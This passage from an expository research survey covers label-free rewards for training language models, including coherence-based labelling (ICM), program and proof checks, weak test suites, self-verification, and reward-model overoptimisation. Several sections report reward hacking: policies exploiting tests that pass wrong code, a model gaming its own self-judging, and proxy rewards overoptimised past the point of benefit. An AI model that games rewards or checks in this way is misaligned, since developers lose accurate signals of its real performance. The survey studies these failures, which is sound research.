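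With these numbers, labelling every claim true gets the best score, even though it is useless. Identical labels are easy to predict, and the two contradictions lower the score by only 4 points (the formula counts each one twice). ICM therefore repairs contradictions directly in every round. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions in place. When they removed the consistency requirement on Alpaca, a dataset of user queries with two responses each, the search almost always gave every claim the same label.

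### Where the supervision comes from

Burns and colleagues introduced an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in 2022. It also relies on contradictions, but it uses the model's internal activations. CCS appends "yes" and "no" to each claim and records the activations for both versions. It then trains a probe, a weighted sum of those activations, to give the two versions opposite and confident scores. Many features besides truth can satisfy that requirement. ICM also requires labels on different claims to predict one another, which rules out some of these features but doesn't guarantee that the labels reflect truth.

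Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the supervision comes from pretraining. They define coherence as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, which is closely related to mutual predictability. In their example, a model gives 30% probability to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% is split equally between four combinations: mustard or some other sauce on burgers, with ketchup or some other sauce on fries. For each food alone, mayonnaise (30%) is less likely than mustard on burgers (35%) or ketchup on fries (35%). But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, at 30% compared with 17.5% for each of the others. The most coherent set of answers can therefore differ from the answers a model would give one at a time.

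Qiu and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, favouring coherent answers gives the best worst-case guarantee among a family of similar methods, provided the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produced the true answers. In practice, this condition matters more than the theorem, because coherence will favour a mistake that is common in the pretraining text and fits well with everything else there.

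A preliminary experiment suggests that comparing answers can reveal what judging them one at a time misses. The researchers had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A tiny model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each one alone, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how much related solutions supported each other. However, GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, and a policy trained against such a measure might learn to exploit it.

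### Self-generated labels against human and true labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM by training Llama base models on its labels and measuring accuracy on held-out claims. They used an 8B model for GSM8K and a 70B model for the other tasks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model can recognise common misconceptions. The comparison labels are true labels for every task except Alpaca, which uses human labels.

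| Task | ICM labels | True or human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, checking solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca, comparing responses | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

On Alpaca, ICM beat human labels by 2.5 points. The human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority view of four annotators. ICM may have won because its labels were less noisy than one person's. The result can't show that ICM's judgements were better than the majority view, since that view counts as the right answer.

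Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM can exceed human judgement on a task that people do poorly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman according to the bloggers' own profiles, the task was to pick the one the man had written. Five hired annotators were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, almost the same as training examples with true labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues revisited these experiments in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) and got about 75% from the same base model with no examples, compared with the roughly 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported. The model is clearly better than people at this task, but the search for coherent labels added little to its accuracy.

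The pattern of errors in the labels also matters. Wen and colleagues built a second set of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. These labels did substantially worse as examples in a prompt. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer the opinions of national and political groups. They similarly found that coherent labels beat equally accurate but less coherent ones by about eight points on two survey datasets.

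This seems to contradict the finding that random reward errors do the least harm, but those errors averaged out over large batches of gradients. A prompt holds far fewer examples (160 for Alpaca), and the model must infer the task from them. Random errors may obscure the task more than coherent errors, which leave it clear but slightly wrong. If so, whether coherent labels help or harm depends on whether the model has found the right concept.

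### The Claude 4 Sonnet comparison

The most ambitious test used a commercial model. Production examples can be thousands of tokens long, so ICM could not fit the whole labelled set in a prompt, and Wen and colleagues replaced prompting with fine-tuning. The model first labels every pair. The procedure then splits the data into several parts, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all but one, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining part. When labels contradict each other, the procedure resolves the conflict in favour of the label the model is most confident in. After every part has new labels, the cycle repeats.

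The team assembled 5,000 pairs of responses and used the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label which response in each pair was more helpful, harmless and honest. They fine-tuned the same model on these labels to produce a reward model, and trained a second one on production-grade human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks.

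The team compared the assistants by scoring their responses to RewardBench prompts with a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. The two assistants scored equally on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on the chat prompts. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were of higher quality for mathematics and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

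The judge was another of Anthropic's reward models, so its scores don't show which assistant people would prefer or which solved more problems. The judge and the self-labelled reward model may also have similar preferences because of similar pretraining, which would favour the assistant trained without human labels.

With 5,000 pairs, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on RewardBench, on average, than the one trained on ICM labels. The difference was largest on two hard subsets, one of chat and one of mathematics, where most of the reward models scored close to chance and the one trained on human labels reached 66%. The two reward models still produced equally good assistants, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark scores poorly predict training results. ICM did better when human labels were scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training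 on 512 human labels by 6% for Sonnet and 15.2% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The results also changed with the size of the model. The June 2025 announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* described an experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku in which both the reward model and the assistant beat their human-supervised counterparts. According to Anthropic, the judge was a preference model based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Between these two models, human labels gained more than self-generated ones, perhaps because the stronger model could learn distinctions from human labels that the weaker one could not.

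### AI feedback and the judge's training

ICM resembles AI feedback, in which a language model's judgements replace human labels. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a model judges which of two responses follows them better. A self-rewarding model judges its own responses and trains on those judgements. These methods need fewer human labels, but if the judging model has already been trained on human preferences, its judgements reflect those preferences. Wen and colleagues apply ICM to base models, which have had no such training.

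For the GPT-4o column in the table above, Wen and colleagues sampled ten labels per claim from GPT-4o, took the majority, and fine-tuned the Llama models on the result. Although GPT-4o had been trained extensively on human labels, its labels did worse than ICM's on all four tasks. On Alpaca, they gave almost the same accuracy as human labels (65.2% and 65.5%). Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o limits its judgement of helpfulness. That would explain the similar accuracy, though the similarity could also be a coincidence.

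Wen and colleagues propose using ICM within constitutional AI to decide which response follows a written principle more closely. People would still write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which falls somewhere between ICM and AI feedback, trains a judge that writes a critique of two responses before choosing one. It starts from Qwen3 models, apparently the versions already trained as assistants. The judge evaluates each pair several times, and each verdict counts as −1 if it favours the first response and +1 if it favours the second. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum determines the new label. For example, if five of eight current verdicts favour the first response, their average is −0.25. If the earlier labels average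 +0.5, the sum is +0.25 and the second response wins. The judge also receives a smaller, additional reward for critiques that resemble the others.

Training on its own coherent judgements raised the 8B judge's average score across five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%. Reinforcement learning on labelled data raised it to 72.5%, and plain majority voting to 71.7%. The one-point advantage over labelled data is small, but it shows that a judge that already performs reasonably well can improve further by training on its own verdicts.

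### What simpler methods recover

Shrivastava and colleagues examined which parts of ICM account for its performance. Their main alternative was bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims, then uses them as examples in the prompt to label more. Combined with a rule against contradictions, bootstrapping closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on true labels. Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability, although labels chosen using earlier labels will tend to be predictable from them.

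In the same set-up, fine-tuning that started from prompts with randomly labelled examples still closed 62–96% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model to within one point of its performance with correctly labelled prompts. The examples helped mostly by showing the model what kind of question it was answering, much as some base models gain from rewards that only teach them the answer format. ICM nearly matches true labels, but this is weaker evidence for coherence than it first appears, because many methods come close on these datasets.

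Shrivastava and colleagues found a further problem with the TruthfulQA result. Its consistency rule used the true labels to decide which answers must share a label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule requires the same label for all four, so a model that correctly labels London as wrong automatically labels the other three correctly.

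Their attempt to reproduce ICM itself, with the original code and settings, also failed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 claims. A developer without true labels could not tell when to stop. The search also takes a lot of compute, because every round requires a new calculation for each claim already labelled. Labelling those 256 claims took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

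Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy with true labels by around ten points. The simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. Their explanation for the difference is that large training runs teach the model something new, whereas self-generated labels can only bring out what it already knows.

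### When coherence finds the wrong concept

Wen and colleagues built one test that ICM was bound to fail, based on an imagined person who loves poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involves the sun. A human-preference reward model could learn this preference from examples. The same limit applies to any preference of a developer, company or user that pretraining doesn't make prominent.

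A harder problem is when the model has learned the right concept but another one is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this and two other difficulties in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They ran bootstrapping, which takes less compute, in place of ICM, together with CCS and several other probes.

In one experiment, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem after reading that a professor supported one of them, picked at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense mostly by less than two, so the damage seems to depend on how salient the feature is to the model. With political statements, almost every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning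 better than the facts, even with a prompt about factual correctness. Human raters may also defer to authority and favour one political side, but replacing them does not remove these biases from a model that learned from human writing.

Unbalanced data was a problem in a more realistic task, distinguishing safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no purely label-free method scored above 0.75. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so random guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with a 70B model but only 0.67 with an 8B one. Results on GSM8K were less consistent. CCS did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right.

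The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions. Every method was about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, or more confident. The researchers' shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), also reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. A reward model trained on those labels would reward liberal opinions as though they were facts.

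Combining several probes, or adding labels from easier tasks, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because label-free methods are most useful where nobody has the labels to check them.

### Moral judgements and the opinions of groups

ICM has nevertheless worked for other researchers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied it to moral questions with four base models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On 2,024 everyday judgements sampled from the Norm Bank collection, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. They were more accurate than prompting the chat versions of the same models, and about as accurate as fine-tuning on human labels.

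Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral theory. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality and from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions.

Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the reward-model comparison. They used ICM to label 4,000 examples, trained a first reward model on them, and used that model to label the remaining examples in a set of about 199,000. The final reward model was 71.3–75.4% accurate, close to one trained on human labels. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the policy trained with this reward model won 71.7% of comparisons against the policy trained with the human-supervised one.

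"Accurate" here means agreeing with crowd workers, and the ETHICS annotators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The study shows that a base model can reproduce common moral opinions without seeing labels, but not that those opinions are right. On its test of social bias, the error rate was 4% with ICM, compared with 12% for base models and 10% for chat models. However, the test counts it as an error to deny that a group *has* a right, even in places where the group lacks it. All the models made far fewer errors when the statements said what rights people *should* have.

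Mahbub and colleagues avoid the question of whose values are right by asking the model to predict a particular group's values. A 70B Llama model given examples labelled by ICM predicted national survey answers correctly 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when given examples with real survey labels. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. The method did less well with most smaller models. With the smallest, OLMo-3-7B, predictions on three of four datasets were worse than with no examples.

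ICM was also weak for some countries, probably because the pretraining data contained too little about them. The researchers added four human labels for each of the three lowest-scoring countries, choosing the questions on which ICM was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the questions at random. They ran this experiment with a single random seed, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

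## Rewards from checks outside the model

Unlike coherent labels, the results of an outside check don't come from the model itself. Such checks are useful because many problems are much harder to solve than to check, a property that He and colleagues call generation–verification asymmetry. For example, finding an indefinite integral can be difficult, but checking a proposed answer numerically at a few points takes little time or computation. The policy can therefore make many attempts, and a program can score them all.

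### Running a program

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model without any human-written problems by having it play two roles. As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it is given the program, input and output with one part missing and tries to work out that part.

Suppose the program takes a number $n$ and counts the positive integers below $n$ that are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. In a deduction task, the solver receives the program and the input 100 and must predict the output, 40. In an abduction task, it receives the program and the output 39 and must find an input that produces it. Since 97, 98 and 99 all work, Python checks the solver's answer by running the program on it, not by comparing it with the original input. In an induction task, the solver receives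 a description and half of a set of input–output pairs, and must write the program. The other half is kept hidden for testing, so a program that only stores the visible answers will not pass.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. If $\bar s$ is the solver's success rate on a task, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar s = 0 \text{ or } \bar s = 1,\\ 1-\bar s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

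A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts receives a reward of 0.75. The formula gives the highest rewards to tasks that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

Here the model writes a program that defines the question, so the program is itself the specification. Nobody has to translate an intention into code, so the check is very unlikely to test the wrong thing. The system accepts a task only if the program runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice.

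Training on these puzzles also improved performance on other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on three programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests. The mean of the two averages was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. The mathematics gain is less impressive given that the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B already averaged 37.0%. Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 16.0% to 19.2% overall, less than the 20.5% it reached when trained on curated mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama model occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, which a reward for the final answer does not discourage.

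### Checking a formal proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a small trusted program, the kernel, to check every step. It can take a mathematician years to find a proof that the kernel checks in seconds. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses this difference on a large scale. According to He and colleagues, it trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal statements.

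The translation software therefore produces the specification. A mistranslation does limited harm when the aim is to train a prover, because a proof can be valid even if it proves the wrong theorem. It matters more when the proof has to confirm the answer to the original question.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to confirm the policy's majority answer to a problem. A 32-billion-parameter model writes up to eight formal statements that the answer is right. A second model of that size selects a statement that matches the original problem, and a third makes up to 16 attempts to prove it.

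Only 84.5% of the answers that this pipeline accepted were correct, even though Lean does not accept invalid proofs. Chen and colleagues trace the errors to the steps before the proof. A valid proof can support the wrong answer if those steps go wrong, as with the mistranslated counting program earlier. They call translation failures conservative because a problem without a usable formal statement cannot earn a false reward. But the translator can also produce a valid statement of a different problem, which can earn one. The translator also did worse on harder problems, producing a statement that Lean could read for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of 2025 AIME problems.

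Statements in published benchmarks have similar faults. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five formal benchmarks, including trivially true statements and others that nobody can prove.

### Predicting held-back text

Reinforcement Pre-Training, a 2025 method, takes its reward from ordinary text. The model receives the beginning of a passage, reasons about what comes next, and earns a reward if it predicts the next token correctly. He et al. point out that this turns trillions of tokens into possible reward signals. A related method, RLP, rewards reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the true next token. If the probability rises from 10% to 40%, the reward is $\ln(0.4/0.1)$, or about 1.39.

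The passage itself supplies the correct answer, so no one has to label anything. But the check measures whether the model can predict what someone wrote, which may not be true. If a document repeats a common misconception, the model is rewarded for predicting it. The check also rejects good alternatives. After "the results were", "surprising" and "unexpected" may fit equally well, but only the word that appears in the text earns the reward.

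### Programs that pass weak tests

Using a check's result as the gold reward assumes that the check accepts only correct answers, accepts all of them, and tests what its designer meant it to test. Programming tests often let some incorrect programs pass.

Suppose a person asks for the counting program above, and the policy writes one that doesn't exclude multiples of 15. It returns the right count for every $n$ up to 15, because no positive number below 15 is divisible by both 3 and 5. The program therefore passes a test suite with inputs 5, 10 and 15, even though it returns 46 instead of 40 for an input of 100.

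Real test suites can also pass incorrect code. *Checking the Checkers* reviews work that expanded the tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80-fold, which lowered measured success by as much as 28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Having a language model write more tests can cause the opposite error, where tests reject correct code. In the same study, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

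Weak tests do not always harm training. In another study in the review, weak tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. The harm depends largely on whether the policy can learn to make the errors that the tests miss.

### Checks that can only reject

Failing a test proves that a program has a bug, but passing one is only weak evidence that the program is correct. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this one-sided verifiability. They measured it on responses from Qwen3-4B before training. The table gives the results as percentages.

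| Task | Check | Rejected responses that were wrong | Accepted responses that were wrong | Wrong responses that the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 100 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 100 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 100 | 20.7 | 91.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and domain rules | 100 | 73.0 | 34.8 |
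| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors | 95.8 | 46.3 | 12.5 |

On TACO, almost two-thirds of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. GRPO would reward all of them. Xu and colleagues propose a method, NOPO, that learns only from rejections. If $c$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt pass the check, each rejected response $y$ contributes a loss proportional to

$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{2}{b}\log\!\big(1+e^{b\Delta}\big), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

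where $b$ is a positive constant. Lowering this loss makes the rejected response less probable, and the pressure fades once the response is well below its starting probability. The factor $c/G$ controls how much the method learns from each prompt. If two of eight programs pass, the weight is 0.25. If all eight fail, it is zero, because nothing indicates which responses should become more likely instead.

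Xu and colleagues measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Qwen3-4B's average over the five tasks rose from 46.9% to 48.9% with GRPO and to 52.9% with NOPO. This measure favours methods that keep a model's responses varied. NOPO probably does this because it never reinforces a particular answer, so its advantage may be smaller for single attempts.

### When the model checks its own answers

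If checking is easier than solving, a model might be able to judge answers it could not reliably produce. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 4, 7 and 8 and the target is 20, finding 4 × 7 − 8 takes some searching, but checking it takes only a multiplication and a subtraction.

One study trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution and was then prompted again to judge whether it was correct, and its verdict was the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy on separate puzzles than with a confidence reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, when the model seemed to be exploiting its own judging, but their accuracy then recovered while true performance kept rising.

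He and colleagues treat this as evidence that self-verification resists reward hacking. The recovery is encouraging, but they report only that the share of correct rewards settled above 0.5, and random yes-or-no guesses would average 0.5. Results also depended on the prompt. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of the two verification prompts they tried, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

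DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system from DeepSeek-AI, also uses self-verification results as rewards, although He and colleagues note that it implements the idea differently. It applies self-verification to mathematical proofs, where checking that each step follows takes far more judgement than calculating the value of an expression.

He and colleagues group self-verification with external rewards because, like running code, it relies on checking an answer being easier than producing one. But the policy still produces the verdict, so a gap in its knowledge can affect both the solution and the judgement, and training can change both at once. Self-verification is therefore better classed as a self-generated reward, though it draws on a different skill from majority voting. How well it works depends on how well the model can check answers. On OlympiadBench, Qwen3-4B caught only about one in eight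 of its wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B caught even fewer.

### How much outside help does majority voting need?

An outside check can also correct majority voting without replacing it. *Checking the Checkers* cites studies that used proofs, code and purchased labels, and concludes that a small amount of outside verification closes most of the gap between majority voting and true labels.

**Proofs.** JURY-RL rewards the majority answer if Lean verifies it. Otherwise, a fallback rule discards that answer and favours the most common remaining one. The table gives average accuracy over nine tests, in percent. The "Proof only" column gives results for training in which no rollout earns a reward when the proof fails.

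| Model | Start | Majority vote | Proof only | Proof and fallback | Teacher's answers | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 32.64 | 33.48 | 35.40 | 35.13 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 30.63 | 31.85 | 32.00 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.23 | 43.90 | 41.82 | 43.90 |

The full method matches true labels on all three models, but more than half of its average gain over majority voting comes from the fallback, which only counts votes. Suppose the correct answer is 40, and of eight rollouts, four reach 40, two reach 46, one reaches 52 and one reaches 33. If Lean fails to prove 40, the rule gives each rollout that reached 46 an advantage of about +1.46, those that reached 40 about −0.04, and the other two about −1.37, so it promotes a wrong answer. If four rollouts had reached 46 and two had reached 40, the rule would promote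 the correct answer after Lean failed to prove 46.

The 32B models in the pipeline are also much larger than the policies they help train. Using a teacher model's answers directly as labels worked about as well for the two smaller policies, so some of the benefit may come from the stronger models rather than from proof.

Another result makes small differences in this table hard to trust. Chen and colleagues tried rewarding the majority answer whether or not Lean proved it. According to their formulas, this is ordinary majority voting, yet it averaged 28.26% on the 1.7B model and 34.16% on the 7B model, well below the majority-voting runs. They attribute the drop to reinforcing false consensus. Unless the implementations differed in a way the formulas omit, the drop must come from variation between runs, and it is larger than JURY-RL's advantage over majority voting.

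**Code.** *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a small coding model to turn each rollout into a Python program. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets extra votes, usually five instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

*Checking the Checkers* reports a precision of 25–39% for the verifier, so most of the answers it accepted were wrong. The verifier can still help if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 10% of rollouts are right, the verifier accepts 60% of those and 15% of the rest, and each accepted rollout gets five votes while each rejected one gets one. Precision is then 31%, but right rollouts average 3.4 votes each and wrong ones 1.6, so the correct answer can outvote a wrong one that is twice as common.

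The method beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%. Gains on MATH-500 were only one or two points, mostly smaller than the spread between runs, but winning all 15 comparisons is unlikely to be luck. Discarding every rollout that the verifier rejected worked less well, since many rejected rollouts were correct.

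When the policy also wrote the checking programs itself, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of the AIME gain, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept less than a fifth of it. Liao and colleagues found the clearest benefit on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, which a solver program can check. Majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while adding the solver raised it to 78.5%.

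**A few true labels.** Buying reference answers for some problems is no longer label-free, but it shows how much outside information is enough. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, choose the problems by estimating how far a true label would change the update. They measure this as the distance between the advantages that the vote and the true label would give,

$$s = \|A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{vote}}\|_2.$$

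If the vote is right, $s$ is zero. If four of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer, $s$ is 2.8 when none of the other four is right and 5.0 when two of them are. Labels are therefore most valuable for problems that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong in the same way.

No one can calculate $s$ before buying the label, so the method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict it. CARE keeps the vote where it looks reliable, buys labels for the 20% of problems with the highest predicted $s$ among the rest, and drops the remainder. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six mathematics tests.

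| Source of labels | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closes between 55% and 88% of the gap, while labels for randomly chosen problems barely help. Dropping doubtful votes seems to matter as much as choosing the right problems to label. With the other selection methods Wang and colleagues tested, including random choice, training on only the labelled 20% worked better than also training on majority-vote labels for the rest.

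### Tasks without a check

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. No program can check whether an essay is persuasive, whether advice suits the person who asked for it, or whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

For open-ended tasks, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, propose rewarding a response according to the probability that a separate, frozen language model assigns to it. With two other language models as judges, the trained policies won 52.5–71.4% of comparisons against their starting points. For one of these policies, a scoring model with random weights still produced a win rate of 55.8%, so part of the gain did not depend on the scoring model's training. Gorbett and Shirazi also say that their method matched training on preference data, but its policy won only 44.0% of comparisons with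 the policy trained that way.

The scoring model is independent of the policy, but it measures how likely a response is, not whether it is correct. Gorbett and Shirazi warn that longer training could push the policy towards the scoring model's style. The scoring model was also instruction-tuned, so the likelihoods it assigns may already reflect human preferences.

In medicine and science, developers often use rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model applies to each response. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which a medical model trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored lower on HealthBench (32.0) than one trained with rubrics based on reference answers (35.9). In essay writing, a program can reject an essay that exceeds its word limit or cites a source that does not exist, but a person, or a model trained on people's judgements, has to choose between the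 essays that remain.

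## How far each reward can be pushed

Developers can scale a reward by optimising a policy harder against it, giving it more data, or applying it to harder tasks. On harder tasks, it may be unclear whether anyone can still recognise a right answer. The first two methods are easier to study because researchers can keep the task the same and see where the gains stop.

Optimisation against a human-preference reward model is limited because the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and training moves the policy towards responses unlike any in that set. Self-generated rewards have a different limit. They change along with the policy, so the policy can learn to make them easier to obtain.

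### Optimising against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the gold reward changes as a policy's proxy reward rises. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so the gold reward came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the 6B model.

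They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence from the original policy of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

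$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ mostly sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how soon it turns down. Both coefficients have different values for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, it would peak at $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 responses. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

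Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but they tested one on new data. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using at most 1,000 responses, and it still held with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies could be optimised further, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as their number of parameters grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it. A 6B policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2B policy because it was better to begin with, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

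A KL penalty did not change the gold reward at any given KL distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses that differ from those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward still rises with the proxy reward, though by only half a point per point on average.

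If this explanation is right, it should help to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. The team derived this gain from their formula and did not test it.

### What more comparisons add

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is limited to $K$, the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

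They derive this from a simplified model of the problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Comparisons reveal which response is better in some pairs. A prompt then arrives, and each response is suitable for it with probability $p$. Any policy that picks a suitable response using the comparisons has an average gain over the starting policy of at most

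$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

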